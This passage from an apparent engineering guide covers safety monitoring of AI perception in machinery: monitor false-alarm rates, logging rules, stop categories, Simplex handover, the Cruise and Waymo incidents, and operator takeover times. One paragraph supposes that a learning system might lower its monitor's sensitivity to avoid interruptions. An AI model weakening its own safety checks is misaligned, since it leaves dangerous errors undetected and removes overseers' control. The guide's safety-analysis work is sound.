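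The researchers then degraded the pictures with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness. With the weakest noise, the check on image quality rejected 99.8 per cent of all the pictures, including every one the network got wrong and nearly all of those it got right. In light fog it rejected a slightly larger share of the correct outputs than of the wrong ones. The check was detecting unusual pictures, whether or not they led to errors. That may be acceptable if such pictures are rare, as Dario and colleagues argue, but it would stop an excavator that works in mist every autumn.

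In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor to catch cases where a widely used detector misses people. They labelled about 64,000 photographs according to whether the detector had missed anyone, and trained the monitor on most of them. For each new photograph, the monitor takes the detector's internal numbers and a description of the scene from a second, general-purpose vision network, converts each into a vector of 64 numbers, and compares the two. It rejects the photograph if the vectors point in very different directions.

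On 2,693 new photographs, the detector alone found 64.3 per cent of the people. With the monitor set to reject 5 per cent of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the remaining photographs. Three ordinary methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65 per cent. Part of the new monitor's advantage comes from its training on labelled misses, but a simpler monitor with the same labels reached only 69.1 per cent.

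The monitor detected the right kind of error, but the evaluation counted every missed person equally, including people too far in the background for a machine to endanger. The monitor also rejects whole photographs without showing where the missed person is. In rain, snow and fog, when the operator also sees less well, the share of people found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, about a quarter of the gain on ordinary photographs.

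A test published in October 2026 came closer to a safety function. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar-based detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. They counted only road users in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one of them, or misplaced it by more than 3 metres, in 918 of 6,019 test frames (a frame is one complete lidar scan). This is how often their best monitor raised false alarms:

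| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Frames without a miss that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

When set to catch 99 per cent of misses, every version of the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested raised an alarm on more than 90 per cent of the frames without a miss. The misses matter for safety because the missed road users were near the car's path, but a manufacturer that needs to catch nearly all of them would have to accept alarms most of the time. Monitors based on confidence scores did worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest score in the frame. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that their monitor can support other evidence but should not raise alarms on its own.

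### False alarms and averaging over time

Even a far better monitor can cause too many alarms, because a camera takes so many pictures. At 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per image gives

10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour,

or one every 100 seconds, and operators soon learn to ignore alarms that frequent. At 5 per cent, the rate in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, the figure would be 1,800 an hour. To keep to one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the monitor could be wrong about only one image in 288,000.

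A manufacturer can reduce the number of alarms by limiting when a detection can raise one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians and has a camera running at 10 images a second. The safety case allows false detections of pedestrians in at most 0.1 per cent of images, but applies this limit only when the radar has found an object that the car would hit within four seconds. If the radar has found such an object for 1 per cent of the driving time, 36 false detections an hour become 0.36, or about one every three hours. This reduction depends on the radar, because the car does not use the camera system to check for objects the radar has missed.

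The monitor can also wait for several suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm. If it wrongly flags one image in 1,000, then at 10 images a second it makes 36 errors an hour. If these errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. In practice, a shadow that causes one error is likely to cause another a tenth of a second later. Suppose each error has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next image. The 36 errors an hour then form about 18 separate episodes, a quarter of which last for at least three images. Waiting for three in a row would therefore reduce false alarms from 36 an hour to 4.5, which is still far more than one in 28,000 hours.

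Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays the response to real errors. If the monitor recognises a dangerous error in 80 per cent of images, independently each time, the first alarm comes after 1.25 images on average and the third consecutive alarm after 4.8, about 0.35 seconds later. At 8 km/h the excavator travels almost 0.8 metres in that time. It detects people at 6 metres and needs 5.2 metres to stop, so the delay would use up almost the entire margin.

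Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor gives a new result for every frame but also uses the previous frames, so it does not have to wait for repeated alarms. This reduced false alarms only modestly. At the setting that catches 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, 1.5 seconds of history cut false alarms in the best version from 82 to 76 per cent. In another version, even 3.5 seconds of history cut them only from 83 to 77 per cent.

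Averaging makes more sense when the machine can tolerate brief errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose software remembers objects it has already detected. As the car approaches a stopped vehicle, the software loses track of the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. An alarm would usually be unnecessary after one miss but would need to come before the 14th. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* similarly requires that, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the system miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Remembering earlier detections does not help when the system has never detected the person.

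### Checking the data on the way in

DGUV Test's Principle 5 requires manufacturers to monitor data quality, because even a perfect network cannot make up for incorrect input. Data that significantly affect a decision need periodic plausibility checks, and sensors may need duplicates. The data must also reach the decision-making part of the system intact.

The system needs a separate check that the camera's pictures are current, because a frozen camera can pass every check on image quality. If it keeps sending the same sharp, well-lit picture of an empty yard, the network will correctly find nobody in that picture. Designers of safety-related data connections have to consider repetition as a standard transmission fault, along with loss, delay, corruption and messages in the wrong order. According to IFA, sequence numbers, timestamps and time limits are suitable countermeasures. On the excavator,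 the camera could number and timestamp each picture before sending it, and the control system could treat an old or repeated number as a fault.

These checks need few resources and are reliable because they test properties that engineers can specify exactly. They also make the other monitors' results easier to interpret. If an image passes these checks but another monitor rejects it, the cause is more likely to be a difficult scene than a loose cable.

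### Recording decisions

Under Principle 6, the manufacturer must record the data behind relevant decisions. DGUV Test recommends timestamping all the data used for a decision and keeping them for a certain period. The manufacturer must specify the relevant parameters before the system goes into operation.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is more specific about how long to keep records. In the version consolidated in May 2026, section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains two logging duties:

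| Record | Machines covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | All machines covered by the section | Five years after the upload |
| Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

Both records are kept only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the annex. The section does not give injured workers or employers a right to see them. After an accident, the year for keeping the decision data may also end before anyone asks for it, leaving only the record of which software was installed.

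If the network missed a person, a log of its outputs would contain only an empty list, as it would for an empty yard. An investigator needs the picture to find out what went wrong. At 10 pictures a second, a camera produces 288,000 pictures in an eight-hour shift, or about 58 gigabytes at 200 kilobytes each. Over 200 working days, that makes more than 11 terabytes per camera. Section 1.2.1 does not specify whether data on "the safety related decision-making process" include the pictures.

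One compromise is to keep the last half-minute of pictures in memory and save them permanently after an event such as a monitor alarm, a disagreement between sensors or an emergency stop. The driver could also have a button for marking an error. This would preserve footage of many near misses, though not those that neither the machine nor the driver detected. Bloomfield and Rushby say logging may itself be a critical function, citing how hard it was to prove conclusively that Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, had failed.

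### Limits on what the machine may change

Section 1.2.1 also requires that faults in the control system's hardware or logic, and errors in its logic, do not lead to hazardous situations. It does not define an error in the logic, so it is debatable whether the network makes one when it works as trained but fails to detect a person. The dispute may matter little in practice, because the section begins with a general duty to design control systems to prevent hazardous situations, and a manufacturer probably could not meet that duty by showing that nothing was broken.

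The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, including during the learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, it must also be possible to correct it at all times to maintain its inherent safety.

An operator who is tired of 36 false alarms an hour will want to lower the monitor's sensitivity, and a learning system might do the same to avoid interruptions. If the risk assessment relies on the monitor, these rules would require the manufacturer to prevent either change, because it could leave dangerous errors undetected. A monitor that compares the network's internal numbers with stored examples also needs new examples whenever the network is retrained, since the same picture may then produce different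 numbers. Without them, the monitor may reject harmless pictures or accept dangerous ones, even though neither it nor the network has a fault.

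## Choosing and reaching a safe state

Detecting a fault protects people only if the machine responds to it. DGUV Test makes the response depend on how critical the fault is but does not define criticality. In practice, a manufacturer has to consider how soon the fault could hurt someone and what the machine can still do without the faulty part. For example, a slow loader has time to finish its trip if a camera is dirty, but not if the brake controller has failed.

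KAN's position paper *Standardization of AI* (2025) calls for a switch to a safe state whenever the overall risk in operation is too high, not only when there is a fault. This would include cases where an AI component is wrong although nothing is broken. The paper applies this to safety functions and to assistance functions that affect safety.

### Four possible responses

Principle 4 of DGUV Test's paper gives four examples of how a control system can keep the risk acceptable. On the invented wheel loader that carries gravel to a hopper, they might look like this:

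| Fault | Response | Option in Principle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt covers part of the rear camera | Continue at half speed | Degraded state |
| The loader is no longer sure of its position on the map | Lower the bucket and wait with the brakes on | Predefined state |
| Person detection fails while the loader is reversing | Brake to a standstill, then cut the power | Controlled shutdown |
| The drive controller stops responding | Cut the power at once | Uncontrolled shutdown |

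DGUV Test describes the degraded state as a temporary equivalent that relies on alternative measures. Half speed qualifies only if it makes up for the camera's lost view. If the dirt hides everything behind the loader, the loader has to stop reversing, because slowing down further can't make up for that loss.

According to the paper, the decision should preferably be made by a technical system rather than a human, because technical measures rank above organisational ones. The decision should also be quick but careful. An AI component may help make the decision only under certain conditions, such as those on data quality, hardware and software. The loader doesn't need AI for this decision, since a conventional program can look up the response in a table.

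### Stop categories

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. DGUV Test's paper does not mention them, but they match its options fairly well:

| Stop category | What happens | Closest option in Principle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts the power immediately | Uncontrolled shutdown |
| 1 | The drive brakes under power, and then the control system cuts the power | Controlled shutdown |
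| 2 | The drive brakes under power and keeps its power at standstill | Predefined state |

A degraded state has no stop category because the machine keeps working. Category 2 leaves the power on, so it suits a machine tool that would otherwise lose its exact position while someone measures a workpiece. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

A "controlled" stop may not include a check that the machine is slowing down. The DGUV's 2018 guide to safety functions in electric drives describes a simple version of the category 1 stop, in which the control system commands the drive to brake and cuts the power after a fixed delay. This version does not monitor the braking, so a defective drive could coast or even accelerate until the delay is over. The guide rules it out for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and could break loose if it is out of balance. The centrifuge needs a version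 that monitors the deceleration and cuts the power as soon as the drum fails to slow down as planned.

A fault can also make a controlled stop impossible. In most modern drives, the frequency inverter that controls the motor's speed also brakes the motor, and a faulty inverter may be unable to do this. The control system often cannot tell what caused the fault, so it usually has to cut the power and let the motor coast. A manufacturer who plans a category 1 stop therefore has to check that people would also be safe if it became a category 0 stop.

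A machine needs a mechanical brake if people would not be safe when its motor lost power. This always applies to a raised load above people, which would drop. In the usual design, springs press the brake shut and power holds it open, so a power cut applies the brake. Because brakes wear, the DGUV guide recommends regular tests in which the motor pushes against the closed brake with 1.3 times the maximum load torque. At least once a year, the machine should also measure how far it travels when the brake has to stop it from a defined speed.

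### How far the machine travels before it stops

Stopping takes distance. Let *v* be the machine's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. During the delay the machine travels *v* × *t*. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the stopping distance is

*s* = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A vehicle that moves at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second every second, needs

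0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres.

Small changes in the conditions make a large difference:

| Situation | During the delay | During braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground, 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
| Level ground, 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 5% downhill slope, 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 3.9 m | 4.5 m |
| Coasting without brakes at 0.2 m/s², from 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 10.0 m | 10.6 m |

On a 10 per cent slope, the vehicle would scarcely slow down because gravity would cancel almost all the braking. Section 3.3.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires self-propelled machines to brake safely under every load, speed, ground and gradient that their manufacturer allows for. The manufacturer therefore has to plan for the worst permitted combination of these conditions.

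The formula also gives the right speed for a degraded state. If the vehicle can reliably detect people up to 3 metres away, it can travel at 2 metres per second and stop with 0.4 metres to spare. If dirt halves that range to 1.5 metres, the vehicle has to slow to about 1.4 metres per second to be able to stop within it.

Because the vehicle keeps moving after a stop begins, the control system has to start the stop at least 2.6 metres before any line the vehicle must not cross.

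### Handing over to a simpler controller

The line on the ground suggests a way to use an AI component that nobody can fully check. The AI component drives while a simple, conventional controller stands by. A switch compares the machine's position and speed with a fixed limit, and if the machine gets too close to that limit, the simple controller takes over and brakes. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, or run-time assurance. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, AI may fly an unmanned aircraft freely within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the boundary, and a conventional guidance system takes control if the aircraft crosses it. The industry guideline F3269-17 endorses this approach for unmanned aircraft.

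The switch responds the same way whether a broken sensor, a programming error or a badly learned route is sending the AI component toward the boundary. Engineers can concentrate on the switch and the simple controller, which has only one job.

Everything depends on the switching condition. The simple controller can save the machine only from a recoverable state, meaning one from which its own braking is still enough. For the vehicle, 2.6 metres from the line looks like the last recoverable moment. But that figure assumes that the vehicle keeps a constant speed during the delay, and an AI component that is making a mistake might accelerate instead. Let *x* be the distance to the line, *A* the strongest acceleration the drive can produce and *T* the longest time between a measurement that still looks safe and the moment the brakes act. The switch has to hand over control no later than when

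*x* = *v* × *T* + ½*A* × *T*² + (*v* + *A* × *T*)²/(2*a*).

The first two terms are the distance covered while the AI component is still in charge, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. With *T* = 0.3 seconds and *A* = 1 metre per second every second, this comes to

0.60 + 0.05 + 2.65 = 3.3 metres.

If the switch waited until 2.6 metres, the vehicle could end up 0.7 metres over the line, and no controller could prevent it.

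Returning control to the AI component needs a separate condition. If it regained control as soon as the vehicle was 3.3 metres from the line, it might drive straight back, and control would switch between the two controllers every few seconds. The manufacturer could require a larger distance, say 5 metres, and a period without alarms. After a fault, a person should check the machine first. Section 1.2.3 of the Machinery Regulation normally requires someone to restart a stopped machine deliberately, whatever stopped it. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this does not create a hazardous situation.

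This works well for lines on a map, because a conventional system can measure position, but less well for people. Bloomfield and Rushby see a dilemma for self-driving cars. A guard without AI can be verified but intervenes crudely, while a guard that recognises the surroundings as well as the main system does will itself depend on AI. For example, if the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a conventional guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard.

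One proposal is to add a layer between the control system and the conventional guard, as nuclear power stations do. Their control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system guarantees that a safe shutdown begins. In a car, an intermediate AI system could change lanes early to avoid a box in the road. It would not be dependable enough to replace the conventional guard, but the guard would have to brake less often. The other option is to simplify the surroundings. A shuttle bus on its own track needs much less perception than one that shares the road with pedestrians.

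### Automatic stops in the Machinery Regulation

The simple controller also needs electricity, and many machines need a radio link. Section 1.2.6 of the Regulation covers the loss, return and fluctuation of both. None of these may lead to a hazardous situation. In particular:

- The machine must not start unexpectedly, for example when the power comes back.
- Its settings must not change in an uncontrolled and dangerous way.
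- It must still carry out a stop command that it has already received, and nothing may hinder the stopping of its moving parts.
- No moving part may fall or fly off, and neither may anything the machine is holding.
- Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command.

A magnetic gripper that drops a steel plate during a power cut would break this rule even if every motor stopped correctly.

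Section 3.3.3 also requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if the machine receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The validation signal is a regular message that shows the link is working.

The Regulation leaves the time limit to the manufacturer. Suppose the remote control sends a message every 0.1 seconds and one in 100 is lost, independently of the others. If the machine stops after two missing messages in a row, it would stop about 3.6 times an hour. If it waits for three, it would stop about once in 28 hours but travel another 0.2 metres at 2 metres per second. Radio links tend to fail in bursts, for example when a machine drives behind a wall, so the manufacturer has to measure how long the gaps last on a real site.

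Stricter rules apply to machines that drive themselves. Under section 3.3, the control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor gives orders. Under section 3.2.4, the supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, while doing so. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

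### The Cruise crash

A machine can choose the wrong safe state if it has the facts wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi could not stop in time and hit her too. It then tried to pull over, dragged her along and came to rest on top of her. She survived with severe injuries. A driverless machine in a workplace also has to decide whether to stop where it is or move somewhere else first.

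*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an investigation commissioned by Cruise, explains that the car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the road-vehicle term for a safe state, and had not detected the person underneath it. Cruise told the US road safety regulator that its cars pulled out of traffic after many collisions and stayed put after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, according to the company's filing as quoted by Fortune (2023), the system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision".

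So the software chose the safe state using the same model of its surroundings that had just failed. It had lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her, and it did not recognise her while the car was dragging her, although part of her legs was visible on a camera. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This would probably have worked, since the remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately.

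Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). In November it recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. The regulator's recall notice (NHTSA, 2023) states that the supervised test cars had already received an update and that the driverless cars would receive it before returning to service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had meanwhile suspended Cruise's licence and accused the company of misrepresenting information.

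Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is once every 400,000 to 4 million hours, which is too rare for road tests to find reliably. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding the problem on paper, by considering what each automatic movement after a collision would do to someone under the vehicle. A machine that cannot rule out that someone is underneath should stay where it is, unless staying is clearly more dangerous, as it would be on a railway crossing.

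### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person's confirmation can do harm too. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited in place for an answer.

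Waymo (2026) gave the details to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first lights went out around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

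The filing mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move but does not estimate how this affected their work. According to an account of a public hearing in March 2026 by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

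Some robotaxis also blocked each other, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing one car could require moving another first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

A simple model shows how a rule that is sensible for one car can fail for a fleet. The numbers are invented because Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has per vehicle. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute for 800 cars. If each car asks once every two hours, about seven requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. In a power cut, each car might ask after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff then need 800/40 = 20 minutes to answer every car once. Each car drives for 10 of those minutes and waits for the other 10, so half the fleet is blocking the road at any time.

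Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes address the cause of this backlog, but they would help less if a different event prompted requests from the whole fleet at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that, after such a response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

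A manufacturer can rely on remote confirmation for isolated events but needs an automatic response for events that affect many vehicles at once. Serious collisions are rare and seldom happen to several vehicles at the same time, so a person will usually be free to answer. A power cut affects every vehicle in the area, so many need help at once and have to wait for staff.

Driverless trucks in a quarry could run into the same problem if their network failed. Since section 3.2.4 forbids them to operate without an active supervisory function, they might all stop at once, and some might block an escape route. The section does not settle whether a truck that has lost its link may drive clear of the route before stopping. The manufacturer could avoid the question by keeping trucks from entering the escape route until their way out of it is clear.

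### Balancing robots

Some machines have no safe way of losing power. A robot on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the motors go limp on a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly over its height, it topples within a couple of seconds and its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). Anyone within 1.7 metres is in danger, and so is anyone under whatever the robot was carrying.

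A category 0 stop therefore creates the hazard. A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing, which requires working motors, sensors and software for as long as it stands. The better option is usually a category 1 stop, in which the robot kneels or sits before the control system cuts the power. This still requires a few more seconds of correct control, which may not be possible if a leg motor is broken or the computer has crashed.

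The Machinery Regulation makes no exception for robots that rely on active control to stay upright. Section 1.3.1 requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn during use, and under section 1.2.6 a power cut must not make moving parts fall. Until a manufacturer can show that the robot will get down safely after any likely fault, the remaining safeguard is to keep people away from it, with either a fence or a protective sensor that makes the robot kneel well before anyone comes within reach of a fall. The ISO project 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots of this kind.

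### Continuing after a fault

A robot that has to kneel after a fault needs parts that still work afterwards, which is a harder requirement than stopping. Two sensors that disagree are enough to trigger a stop, but to keep moving, the control system has to identify which one is wrong. The usual solutions are a third sensor, so that two can outvote one, or sensors that reliably detect their own faults.

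The same applies to everything else the manoeuvre needs, including the computer, the motors and the power supply. According to the DGUV guide, no drive with built-in safety functions known in 2018 had a duplicate power section, and a duplicate would not have helped in a power cut. Some inverters can brake a motor for a while after the power fails, using energy the motor feeds back as it slows down, but others lose all control of the motor immediately. The Regulation's requirements for ordinary machines are simpler. Where safety requires it, a self-propelled machine must have a separate emergency brake with independent control in case the main brake fails. If the power-assisted steering loses its supply, the driver must still be able to steer until the machine has stopped.

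How long the machine may continue depends on the chance of another fault. If the remaining channel fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during the 10 seconds the machine takes to kneel is about 1 in 3.6 million. The chance that it fails during an eight-hour shift is about 1 in 1,250, almost 3,000 times as high. It may be acceptable to finish a manoeuvre on the remaining channel but not the whole shift, so a degraded state should have a time limit that the operator cannot extend.

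If person detection has failed, the machine can continue only if something else protects people, such as a conventional sensor with a shorter range, combined with a speed low enough for the machine to stop within that range.

### The cost of needless stops

A machine cannot stop at the slightest doubt, because unnecessary stops interrupt its work. The earlier example of an excavator with a runtime monitor had 4.5 false alarms an hour. If each one stopped the machine for two minutes, it would lose 9 minutes an hour, or 15 per cent of its working time. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the same concern in nuclear power, where an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

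Needless stops can also hurt people. A sudden stop can throw a load off a forklift or cause the vehicle behind to hit it. After a stop, workers may step into the danger zone to find out what is wrong.

A manufacturer can compare the two kinds of harm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the expected harm if the machine ignores a real alarm, and *C* the expected harm from a stop. Stopping reduces the harm overall if

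*p* × *H* > *C*.

If ignoring a real alarm is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping, the machine should stop even if only one alarm in 500 is real. This comparison favours stopping for most machines near people, but not for a balancing robot that would fall on someone or a truck on an escape route, because stopping does much more harm in those cases.

A graded response lowers *C*. The vehicle can brake gently at the first suspicious image and stop only if the suspicion persists. A false alarm then slows it for a few seconds, and the operator has less reason to disable the monitor. Slowing from 2 metres per second to 1 also shortens the stopping distance from 2.6 metres to 0.8. The vehicle must still begin the full stop while it has enough room to complete it, in case the suspicion is correct.

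## Designing the interface around human abilities

A machine can hand a problem to its operator instead of stopping. The invented wheel loader does this when it announces that automatic mode will end in 10 seconds. The handover works only if the operator notices the signal, understands it and reaches the controls in time. An accurate warning can still fail if the operator is wearing ear protection or has watched the loader do nothing unusual for three hours. DGUV Test therefore requires the interface to be ergonomic, meaning it must suit what people can see, hear and reach, and what they can keep doing throughout a working day.

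### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers ergonomics in section 1.1.6 of Annex III. The manufacturer must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking at least seven principles into account. Several concern the body, such as allowing for differences in size and strength, and one tells manufacturers to avoid a work rate that the machine determines. Two others matter most for automated machines:

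- Principle (e) is to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".
- Principle (f) is to adapt the human-machine interface to the foreseeable characteristics of the operators. It expressly includes machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy.

The loader's display shows how easily a manufacturer can neglect principle (f). It marks each state with a green, amber or red bar and a line of text. An operator who cannot tell red from green has to rely on the text, and a seasonal worker who does not know the language has to rely on the colour. A different symbol for each state would help both. Section 1.1.2 also requires manufacturers to consider the constraints of protective equipment, such as the difficulty of using a touchscreen with gloves on.

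Principle (e) is harder to satisfy. Under the loader's state table, the operator must watch the work area in automatic mode and be ready to take over. Doing this for eight hours requires the lengthy concentration that the annex lists as something to avoid. Manufacturers only have to take the principle into account when they reduce strain, so some monitoring is still allowed. But a manufacturer who counts on the operator to notice every person the loader misses is relying on that same lengthy concentration. Section 1.2.1 also requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations. A lapse of attention after hours of uneventful watching is easy to foresee, so the manufacturer cannot simply blame the operator.

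### Why people are poor at watching automatic machines

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic control and take over when it fails. The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft.

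According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people lose concentration after about 30 minutes when there is little to see. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over control is difficult too. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect like a beginner. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately cannot do that. The alarm also means something is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

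*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument and reports no new experiment. The half-hour limit on attention comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, whereas a loader operator sees trucks and people come and go. That activity may keep the operator alert for longer, but the event the operator needs to catch, the loader failing to detect a person, is still rare.

Operators may also stop watching a machine because it has worked well for so long, an over-reliance often called automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so operators can become less attentive as a machine becomes more reliable.

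As an invented example, suppose the loader makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and its operator misses 10 per cent of these errors, or one every 100 hours. The manufacturer then improves the AI component so that it makes an error only every 100 hours. The operator, who now hardly ever sees an error, misses 60 per cent of them, or one every 167 hours. The AI component makes a tenth as many errors, but the loader is only 1.7 times as safe. A manufacturer who assumed that the operator would still miss only 10 per cent would expect one missed error every 1,000 hours.

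Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. The loader's operator could drive a few loads by hand each morning. Faking failures to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting the system. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. If a loader steers to compensate for a slowly deflating tyre, the operator can't see the problem until the loader can no longer compensate.

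Such remedies can have side effects. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to the field's standard solutions, including training, procedures and design, which can make a problem worse. For example, an extra alarm meant to keep the operator alert also adds to the alarms the operator must deal with.

The most direct way to satisfy principle (e) is to make constant watching unnecessary. If conventional sensors stop the loader whenever somebody comes too close, the operator can do other work and respond when the loader signals for help.

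### How long people take to take over

How much notice the loader has to give depends on how fast people respond. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

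The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which the drivers had no reason to hurry. Comparisons within studies show what made people slower or faster:

| Condition | Average change in take-over time | Five studies or fewer? |
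|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | No |
| Having a larger time budget | +1.35 s | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | No |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | No |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of only on a display | −1.41 s | Yes |

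The analysis found no consistent effect of age on take-over time. Drivers took longer when they had more time, so a long take-over time does not prove that a driver could not have responded sooner. Holding something, such as a phone, slowed drivers much more than only looking at something else, probably because it takes time to put the object down.

Operators at work probably take over more slowly than these figures suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants knew that they were in an experiment and often took over more than once, whereas an operator who gets one request a month is closer to a first-timer every time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the averages hide individuals who took much longer, and that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well. Takeover times would not reveal the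 mode confusion that followed some handovers in the 2025 Gothenburg road study, for example.

The slow responses matter most for safety. Suppose the loader's operators take 4 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1.5 per cent of responses would then take longer than 10 seconds. With five handovers a shift and 200 shifts a year, the 10-second countdown would run out before the operator took over about 15 times a year. The loader therefore has to brake to a standstill when the countdown ends, rather than just release the controls.

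A longer countdown would reduce the number of missed handovers, and so would one that varied with the operator's state. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) is about the second approach. To vary the countdown, the loader would need reliable information about what the operator is doing. If it wrongly classified the operator as ready, it would give the shortest countdown to someone who needed a longer one.

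### The 10 seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

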